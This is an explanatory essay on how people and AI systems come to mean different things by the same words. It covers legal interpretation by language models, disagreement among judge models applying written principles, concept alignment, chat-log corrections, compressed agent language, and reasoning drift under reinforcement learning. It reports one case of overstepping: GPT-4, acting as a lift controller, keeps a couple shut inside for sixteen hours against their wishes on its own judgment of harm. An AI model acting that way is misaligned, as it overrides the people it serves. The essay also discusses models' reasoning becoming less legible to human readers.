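When a person and an AI system interpret a request differently, the difference often goes unnoticed at first. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a poster that should be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The user wants less text and bolder shapes, but the AI system adds bright colours and cartoons. If she then asks for something less childish, the system may tone down colours she liked without cutting the text.

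They propose that the system should display its interpretation so that the user can correct it directly. For the poster, the display would include the features the system is considering, the value it has chosen for each, any limits it must respect, and which features matter most. The user can add information, such as that the poster will hang in a school hallway. She can suggest another way to think about the task, such as imagining a child who sees the poster from a distance. Or she can change the interpretation by saying that readability matters more than novelty. After each correction, the user and the system check whether their interpretations still differ in a way that matters for the task.

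The following constructed exchange applies this method to the folder. Suppose the folder also contains a parking permit that expired three years ago and that nobody renewed. The user asks the agent to delete the old files. Before deleting anything, the agent replies that it takes "old" to mean unchanged for a year and would delete the budget, the lease and the permit. The user answers that the lease is still in force, and that by "old" she means replaced by something newer.

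The agent applies her definition and says it would now delete the budget and the draft but keep the permit, since no newer permit has replaced it. It asks whether that is right. The user had not thought about the permit, and she tells the agent to delete expired documents too. The agent then lists all three documents for deletion, and she approves.

| File | Agent's first interpretation | User's definition | Final agreement |
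|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | delete | delete | delete |
| Draft | keep | delete | delete |
| Lease | delete | keep | keep |
| Permit | delete | keep | delete |
| Final report | keep | keep | keep |

Listing the files worked better than a definition alone would have. If the agent had said only that it would delete "out of date" files, the user would probably have agreed, and the agent would have deleted the lease. She also learned from the question about the permit that her definition did not cover everything she wanted to delete. The user and the agent finally agreed on a meaning that neither had started with.

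Subramonyam and colleagues developed their framework from earlier research and their own design work. They illustrate it by reinterpreting problems users had with three existing systems, but they have not tested whether it helps people. They also caution that the interpretation a system displays may not reflect what happens inside the model. An agent could state the agreed rule correctly and still delete files by date, so the user has reason to check the list as well as the rule.

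## How models read rules and laws

The agent's list of files helped because the user was there to correct it. People who write laws, insurance policies or guidelines for AI systems are usually absent when someone else applies their words, so readers have to work out from the text alone whether a new case falls under the rule.

Rules are a good test of shared meaning because people and models can start from the same public text, and ordinary life supplies many cases to apply it to. Differences in reading also have consequences. In a recent US case, a contractor had insurance for his "landscaping" work. He installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, the daughter injured herself on it, and the contractor's claim depended on whether installing a trampoline was landscaping. Two readers may agree about lawns and flower beds for years and then disagree about a trampoline, much as plus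 and quus give the same answer for every sum so far but differ on a later one.

### Ordinary meaning in court

US judges often give a legal text its ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers of English would understand it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that polling 100 of them would be the most useful way to find that meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with something close to such a poll, an earlier study that asked more than 1,300 Americans about 138 insurance scenarios. Each scenario defined a kind of coverage and described a loss, and about 30 people judged whether the policy covered it.

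The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. They asked whether John was covered, offering the answers as "yes or no" or "no or yes", and whether he was not covered. They asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with the statement that he was covered, and with the statement that he was not. They also offered the two verdicts as options A and B, in both orders. Most of the models had little or no posttraining, because the researchers wanted to test whether a huge amount of text is enough to teach a model what words ordinarily mean. They also included GPT-4.

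Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. GPT-4 was more consistent than the rest, though the published counts imply that about 18 per cent of its answers differed from its most common verdict on the scenario. Its answers changed most with the double negative, which asked whether it disagreed that John was not covered. People find such questions hard too, but nobody gave them the nine wordings, so the study doesn't show how consistent a person would have been.

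The researchers subtracted the probability a model gave to "not covered" from the probability it gave to "covered", then checked how well the difference predicted the share of people who said "covered". With its best prompt wording, GPT-4 accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers (R² = 0.60) and the largest Llama model for 52 per cent. No other model exceeded 27 per cent. With the best possible cut-off, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority verdict in 83 per cent of scenarios, whereas always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent. No model could have scored perfectly, because a poll of 30 people can easily be 9 percentage points off.

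One of GPT-4's errors involved a sculptor whose insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The prompt included an instruction to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is an internal source. GPT-4 may have answered that narrower question and overlooked that paint is not water.

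Purushothama and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining is not enough for this task, and they advise judges against asking a model directly what a word means. They also warn of "prompt shopping", in which a litigant rewords the question until the model gives the answer the litigant wants.

### The case for consulting a model

Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on a federal appeals court, asked chatbots about "landscaping" in the trampoline case. He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from text ranging from novels to internet comment threads. In a later case, about whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" them, he proposed a smaller role for models, as a supplement to dictionaries. David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argued in 2024 that a model need not be perfect if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.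 A judge can misuse dictionaries, for example, by choosing one whose definition supports the result they want.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that a model's answers may be unreliable and may not measure ordinary meaning at all. Purushothama and colleagues give a reason for the second doubt. A model asked what "landscaping" means may repeat what people have written about the word, for instance in dictionaries, and that can differ from how people use it.

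Defenders answer the first doubt by pointing out that human judges vary too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Jonathan Choi, who tested models on thousands of paraphrases, reported how much the models' probabilities moved but not how often their verdicts changed. It adds that researchers can measure a model's uncertainty, so courts can decide when to distrust the model. Purushothama and colleagues did count changed verdicts and found a great many for the older models.

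The two sides also judge the same level of accuracy differently. Eric Martínez found in 2025 that GPT-4 gave the same answer as most lay people on 78 per cent of questions from decided cases. He concluded that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues think a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. Martínez's comparison is more relevant if the alternative is a judge's own intuition, but a survey of 100 people would be a better guide than either the model or the judge.

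### Newer models

This result holds only partly for newer models. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, who collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, the model gave relatively stable verdicts when the wording changed, but they still did not closely match people's.

Reasoning may even widen the gap. In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, a study of legal classification, GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more reasoning made results worse. The study attributes this to models treating ambiguous terms too critically. The newest models do well on legal work in general. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.56 per cent in October on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks. But a model that does well on legal work can still be a poor guide to how a policyholder understands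 "accessory".

Models can also get many rulings right by favouring the more common outcome. In *Judge AI* (2026), models decided appeals in which precedent favoured one side and the defendant was either sympathetic or not. When precedent called for upholding the lower court, newer models almost always did so, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. They were less consistent when precedent called for overturning it. Most real appeals fail, so the models may have been partly following that pattern instead of the precedent.

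In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) points out that earlier comparisons of models and people mostly ignored whether a model's "4" meant the same as a person's. They asked only whether both ratings moved in the same direction when a detail of a case changed. Suppose a hidden fee lowers people's rating of a contract's fairness from 4 to 3 and a model's from 6 to 5. The model and the people agree about the effect of the fee, but if a court voids contracts rated below 4, it would void this one based on the people's rating and uphold it based on the model's.

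### Five judges and one rule

Developers also write rules for models. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges responses against written principles, and developers use its judgments in training. If the judging model reads a principle in an unexpected way, the trained model learns that reading.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models differ when judging whether a response obeys a rule. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and took responses from real conversations with chatbots. Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then judged each response against each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models gave split verdicts on more than half of the responses. They split most often on a rule requiring a response to "clearly recognize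 a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment and protection against discrimination". Their verdicts on that rule were split for 94 per cent of responses, compared with 21 per cent for a rule about respecting freedom of thought and expression.

The researchers also told the judges how to interpret the rules, using twelve methods based on those of US courts. The narrow method applies the words as written, without guessing at their purpose. The broad method serves the purpose, even where that means departing from the words. Here is how the equality rule might apply to two invented responses:

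| Response | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for lentil soup | breaks the rule, because it recognises no right to equality | obeys it, because it treats nobody unfairly |
| A job advertisement that affirms everyone's right to equal treatment, then asks for applicants under 35 | obeys the rule, because it recognises the right | breaks it, because it discriminates by age |

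The two readings give opposite verdicts in both cases, although neither depends on an unusual meaning of "equality". When He and colleagues did not state a method, all five judges leaned towards the broad reading on average, but most leaned towards the narrow one on a rule about being ethical and avoiding harm. If a developer states no method, a model will still apply one, and which one varies from rule to rule.

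He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave the verdict y. If all five agree, D is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97. These are the averages over 5,000 responses for the five rules that had divided the panel most:

| What the response must do | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
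|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Stating a method usually reduced disagreement, and the best method reduced it by between a quarter and a third. But no method was best for every rule, and the last column overstates the benefit because it selects the best method after the results are known. Judges using the same method can also still differ, since they may disagree about a rule's purpose.

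Some of the original disagreement probably comes from the way He and colleagues adapted the rules. Anthropic wrote its principles for choosing the better of two responses, and the researchers turned them into requirements for a single response. A judge comparing two soup recipes can ignore a principle about equality, but has no good answer when asked whether one recipe "clearly" recognises equality. People also vary a good deal even in how they understand the word "penguin", and the study had no human panel, so it cannot show whether five people would have disagreed less often.

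He and colleagues then had a model rewrite ambiguous rules so that one judge model would reach the same verdict under all twelve methods. "Discourage and oppose torture" became "not promote or condone torture", and the average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. A response that doesn't mention torture, such as a soup recipe, now complies. Another rewriting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement for at least one original song or rhyme promoting safety. Most of the seven people who checked that revision thought the meaning had changed. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule still means what its writers intended.

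### Concepts before values

If models misread the words people use to state their values, training them on those values may not produce the intended behaviour. *Concept Alignment* argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. In its example, a young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a wide glass and a tall one, and still believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult may quarrel even though both want equal shares, and an observer could mistake this for a disagreement about fairness.

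The same problem arises when a machine learns people's goals by watching them, as Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goals that would best explain a person's actions. If ζ is the route someone takes, R is what she finds rewarding and T is how the world responds to her actions, the observer calculates

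P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) P(R)

This assumes that she plans with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues let the observer also infer T̃, the simplified picture that she may be using:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. Suppose an observer sees her choose the restaurant on two days. On a third day she is in another part of town, where she can reach a branch of each from the street, and she chooses the bakery. Suppose also that Alice picks the place she prefers nine times out of ten when she thinks she can reach both. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she is certain to choose the restaurant on the first two days. The probabilities of her three choices are then:

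| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked building | She does not know |
|---|---|---|
| the bakery | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| the restaurant | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

An observer who takes her knowledge for granted uses only the middle column. Starting with no opinion about her preference, this observer finds a 90 per cent probability (0.081 / 0.090) that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to know or not adds up each row and finds an 83 per cent probability (0.909 / 1.090) that she prefers the bakery. More days like the first two would make the first observer more confident of the wrong answer.

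Rane and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulated mazes, where small notches in the walls served as the unlocked buildings. When the simulated walker overlooked the notches and could not reach the preferred goal without them, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. The method that also inferred the walker's picture of the maze got it right. They also give a limit on how far apart the results of the two methods can be:

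difference in total reward ≤ γ |R|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before, |R|ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward or penalty at one step, and the last term measures how much the walker's picture differs from the real maze. The fraction is 90|R|ₘₐₓ when γ is 0.9 and 9,900|R|ₘₐₓ when γ is 0.99. The formula shows that the damage can be great when plans are long, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

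They then showed the routes to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised that the notches were passable. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 per cent inferred the right preference. In the hard one, where the walker preferred the goal that was sometimes out of reach, 70 per cent did. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the fuller method and at 0.76 with the standard one, though across only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that walkers might not notice the notches, so the experiment shows that people can allow for another person's limited view when told about it, but not that they would do so unprompted.

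Alice's mistake is also more like ignorance than a difference in concepts. She knows what an unlocked building is but doesn't know that this one is unlocked. The folder is a better example of a difference in concepts. An agent that sorts files only by date would see the user delete a five-year-old budget and a week-old draft, then keep an eight-year-old lease and yesterday's report. The agent would find no consistent preference, although the user has a simple one that the agent lacks the concept to describe.

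### When the disagreement is about values

People and an AI system sometimes share a concept but disagree about what matters. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. GPT-4 had heard of a deadly virus outside and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside. It acknowledged that imprisonment could count as harm but judged the virus worse. Sixteen hours later, with one passenger in tears, it still would not open the doors. Most people would have let the couple out, but they could still mean the same thing by "harm". They may give more weight to freedom, or doubt the rumour of a virus because it came from an earlier passenger.

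Researchers could test whether the disagreement is about the word "harm" by asking the couple and GPT-4 to avoid it. They could instead describe the situation as being shut in a lift for sixteen hours, with a certain chance of infection outside. If they then agreed about what to do, they had probably differed over what "harm" covers. If they still disagreed, researchers could ask each side how likely infection was, and then what to do if the chance were exactly one in a hundred. If they disagreed even with the chance fixed, the disagreement would be about values.

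"Reasonable", which appears throughout the law, allows a more exact test. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but were usually less varied. Some typical answers were far apart:

| Reasonable amount of | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
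| Time the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Time before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| A carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues suggest that models favour the government and perhaps companies, which would be a difference in values. But US immigration law sets a 90-day period for carrying out a removal order, so the models may have been repeating the statute. The models may also use "reasonable" to mean what is usual, while people use it to mean something closer to what is right.

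Earlier research by Kevin Tobia suggests a way to separate these explanations. He found that the amount people call reasonable tends to lie between the amount they think is average and the amount they think is ideal. Researchers could ask models for all three amounts.

| Where the model differs from people | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|
| The average amount | beliefs about the facts |
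| The ideal amount | values |
| Only the reasonable amount | the use of the word "reasonable" |

Patel and colleagues asked roughly half of their human participants for ideal amounts instead of reasonable ones, but asked the models only for reasonable amounts, so their data cannot settle the question.

The test would work less well for "harm". Some people would say a justified quarantine restricts a person without harming them, while others would call it a harm worth accepting. For the first group, deciding that something is a harm already involves judging it to be wrong. A person and a model who used the word that way could not agree on what counts as harm before comparing their values, because that agreement would depend on some of those values.

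## How models' vocabulary departs from users' in everyday use

When a model misunderstands them, most users correct it and carry on. Few would ask it for average, ideal and reasonable amounts to find out why. Chat logs preserve users' corrections and record what happens when no researcher has designed the task. Researchers can't use them to find misunderstandings that nobody noticed, such as a model deleting a lease that the user never looks for. In 2026 users also began to complain that they could not understand what models wrote to them.

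### Corrections in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares conversations with OpenAI's models, drawn from the WildChat and Bing Chat datasets, to conversations in the MultiWOZ dataset, where a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample.

| Kind of turn | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
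|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies something | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies something | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues may have swapped their figures for how often users corrected a model (18 per cent of turns) and how often they rephrased (5 per cent). They also write that 10.7 per cent of WildChat sessions repeated a request from the previous half hour, and that this is higher than the rate of correction, which can't be true if that rate is 18 per cent. Either way, users corrected or rephrased in 23 per cent of their turns with a model, compared with 7 per cent of their turns with a person.

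The study's best-known result is that models ask for clarification a third as often as their users do. The people who played the assistant also asked in only 2 per cent of turns, so the logs don't show that a person in the model's place would have asked more often. Follow-up questions are better evidence of a difference, because users asked 15.6 times as many as models but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants. Models also often acknowledged requests by writing "I understand" or repeating what the user had asked for. These acknowledgements are weak evidence of common ground, because an agent can repeat "delete the old files" and still delete a lease the user wanted to keep.

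Shaikh and colleagues then gave models requests from WildChat that seemed likely to need a clarifying or follow-up question. The models asked a suitable one about 2 per cent of the time. With a second program to predict when a question was needed and prompt it to ask, a small Llama model scored 54 per cent on the whole test, while models without this help averaged 23 per cent. This suggests that the models failed to ask mainly because nothing prompted them to.

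These counts describe early chatbots, since WildChat's million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026). *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a more recent study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, gives examples of users' corrections. One student wrote "no i mean without using boolean", and another explained that the "difference" in question was about how a computer stores data. Both students were adding a condition that the model had missed, and neither had to explain what a word meant. A high rate of correction is therefore much stronger evidence that models misread requests than that they understand words differently.

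*Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that people who answer a model's clarifying questions may feel better understood and so check its work less, even if errors remain. It offers this as a reason for research, not as a finding.

### Claudish

"Claudish" is a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of similar agents. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng, in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, describes it as very concise and full of technical expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". *Compile by Training* (2026), which describes a translator between Claudish and plain English, also mentions hyphenated compounds ending in "-shaped" and "-gated". Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, quote an example from the translator: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only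 owners can merge changes (add them to the shared code).

The evidence that people find this hard to read is mostly anecdotal. In Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), the engineer Vicki Boykis reports that she can no longer follow the titles and descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. She can still read code, so she blames the growing number of automatically generated explanations.

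Gruber (2026) quotes an analysis by Louis Abraham, who sorted pull request descriptions on GitHub into eight groups by their vocabulary. One group, whose vocabulary Gruber attributes to Claude, grew from 1.0 per cent of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45 per cent by the middle of 2026. This growth could have occurred because engineers changed how they write or because they handed the writing to agents. The figures also don't measure whether anyone understood the descriptions.

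A reader can fail to understand such text for at least three reasons. Suppose the agent with the folder reports: "Deletion is expiry-gated. The lease is load-bearing. The second exception stands."

| Phrase | Why the user might not understand it | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| "expiry-gated" | she has never seen the word | a definition: the agent deletes a document only if it has expired |
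| "load-bearing" | she knows the word from walls | an explanation of what depends on the lease |
| "the second exception" | she has not seen the list of exceptions | the list |

A reader who meets an unfamiliar word at least knows she is missing something, but she may not notice when a familiar word has a new sense. Similarly, the models in Wu and Xiao's tests made more errors with redefined common words than with invented ones. A reader could misread "land" in the translator's example this way, because programmers use it to mean merging a change and other people don't. Missing context is a separate problem from vocabulary, and a translator that sees only one sentence cannot supply it. Boykis's complaint could involve any of these problems.

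Deng points out that many of the words come from existing technical fields and were just less familiar to him. So when a user is puzzled by "gated", the agent may be using the word as engineers do, in a sense the user hasn't learned.

### How unusual the language is

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured features of English that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. They compared conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models with film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and students' essays. The nine larger models all used rare word combinations more often than people did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things, as in "is_file() swallows that and returns False", where a piece of code hides an error. Another feature was the use of nouns as verbs,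 as in "calendar it".

To check whether people would write the same way if they had the same things to say, Clark and colleagues translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same content but changes the wording. Many of the unusual features became less common. Translation software tends to produce common phrases, so it would remove some unusual features from anyone's prose, but it changed the output of small Llama models much less. The larger models had therefore probably used unusual wordings where ordinary ones were available. Clark and colleagues did not test readers, so although their data show that the text has features associated with difficulty, they do not measure how much people misunderstood.

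The style also changes from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, reports a user's impression that each of Claude Code's verbal habits lasts until the next model replaces it. A user who learns one model's vocabulary may have to learn another's a few months later.

### How training can change a model's language

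One possible cause of the compressed style is pressure to use fewer words. Users sometimes apply this pressure deliberately. 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* describes a tool that makes agents write more tersely to save money. Clark and colleagues suspect that training can have a similar effect if it rewards correct answers and penalizes long ones. They trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. The model learned to omit the optional "that" in constructions it had practised and in similar ones it had not, such as "sure that". This changed its grammar, but the experiment did not test whether any word acquired a new sense.

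Sullivan and Koller studied a broader change, which they call language drift. Their concern is reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, or RLVR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. Nothing in the reward requires the reasoning to be good English. They define drift as

LD(π) = Eₓ [ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where x is a question, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, π is the model's distribution, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how poorly π predicts text drawn from P. They prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on this quantity, whereas training a model to imitate written solutions does.

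They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, but their definition counts being right more often than people as drift. Suppose people answer a sum correctly 90 per cent of the time and give one particular wrong answer otherwise. A model that does the same has no drift. If it gives the wrong answer only 1 per cent of the time, its drift is about 0.14, and at 0.1 per cent it is about 0.37, even if it words its reasoning exactly as people do. The proof therefore does not establish that a model must write strangely to solve hard problems.

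Nobody can calculate P, so Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead. They trained three small models on school arithmetic, using RLVR in some runs and imitation of written solutions in others. They then showed part of each solution, without the question, to other models, which had to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR made the solutions less legible than imitation did. For Qwen, it made almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could solve about 61 per cent of the problems, compared with 8 per cent for Llama and 3 per cent for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover a new way to solve a task, because it develops new habits of language as it does so. The pattern fits this explanation, but they tested only three models, and Qwen may differ from the other two in other ways.

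They also repeated each kind of training five times from different random seeds and had the resulting models read one another's solutions. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR predicted each other's answers less well than models trained by imitation did, even when the two groups had similar accuracy. The separate RLVR runs had apparently diverged. If so, learning to read one model's reasoning would only partly prepare someone to read another's, even if both models had the same starting point and the same training exercises.

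A model's text can become harder to read without its words changing meaning. In one solution, a model wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", when the $100 was for grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the phrase refers to. It could also be careless shorthand, since a dog owner at the groomer's might say that the dog cost her $100. In another solution, the model worked out "2 fewer than 25" as "2 − 25 = 23". Davidson's principle of charity suggests reading "2 − 25" as "2 less than 25", which makes the calculation correct. Showing that this is the model's notation and not a slip would require evidence that it regularly uses the minus sign this way.

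The study examined small models' reasoning, while complaints about Claudish concern large models' messages to users. The same process may explain both, but this is still a conjecture.

### Words in a community of agents

People stabilise the senses of new words by using them with each other and remembering how others used them. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, looked for the same process on MoltBook, a forum with over 170,000 registered AI agents. They compared its first eight weeks with Reddit and PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. For each week, or each month on PTT, they computed an embedding for each word from the words that appeared near it, and measured how far that embedding had moved since the previous period.

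| | MoltBook | Reddit | PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in a word's embedding | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Overlap between a word's old and new neighbours | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Correlation between one change and the next | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.622 |

The overlap is the number of neighbours a word has in both periods divided by the number it has in either. With 25 neighbours per word, this means a typical word on MoltBook kept about 11 from one week to the next, compared with about 14 on Reddit. The word "crustafarian", which means a follower of a religion that agents had founded on the site, spread to more than 521 agents. Its neighbours at first included "crustafarianism" and "tenets", and later "scripture" and "taoism".

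Lin and colleagues conclude that words can persist among agents without acquiring stable senses, and suggest that this is because the agents' weights do not change in response to what they read on the forum. The data support the claim about persistence better than the claim about senses. A word's neighbours can change when the topic does, so "crustafarian" may have kept its meaning while agents began comparing their religion with others. The correlation in the last row is also hard to interpret. A newly founded Reddit forum scored only 0.082 in its first eight weeks, which was lower than MoltBook's score but, unlike MoltBook's, distinguishable from chance. Eight weeks is also too short to tell whether a forum's vocabulary will settle.

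### When people adopt models' words

Deng says that he now catches himself calling things "byte-identical" or "something-gated". Beyond this anecdote, *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of chatbots had become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. Brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices also led people to adopt them.

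Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that models' output can change a human community's own usage if people repeatedly select and reuse it. Externalists usually ask the converse question, whether a model can inherit meanings from the community. A common phrase becomes a norm once people correct departures from it, expect others to use it, or write it into official documents. In Liapis and Panagopoulos's hypothetical example, teachers might adopt a model's phrases for feedback and put them into marking guides, after which pupils could lose marks for writing differently. The existing data mostly concern how often people use certain words, and there is no evidence yet that models have changed the inferences a community draws from a word.

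Such a change could occur in the folder example. Suppose agents throughout a company call a file old when nobody has changed it for a year, and the company writes this into its records policy. New employees learn the word from the policy. When the user says that her eight-year-old lease is not old, her colleagues now correct her. If the way a community uses a word helps determine its meaning, her sentence may now be false, though it used to be true. A test comparing the agent with her colleagues would show more agreement than before, although only the people have changed. To detect this, researchers would need to keep human judgments from before the change, or find people who rarely use models.

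In this example, people still decide which usage to accept. Liapis and Panagopoulos likewise give models' output no authority of its own. More radically, models' use of a word might count directly towards its meaning, as another speaker's would. If so, and if agents wrote most of the text containing "old", the word's meaning could shift even if no person used it differently. An externalist who wants to avoid this result has to explain why agents' use doesn't count. One answer is that ordinary speakers defer to people who know more, as they do to botanists about elms, and have not given agents that role. But people can defer to models too, and Judge Newsom took a step towards this when he asked chatbots what "landscaping" meant.
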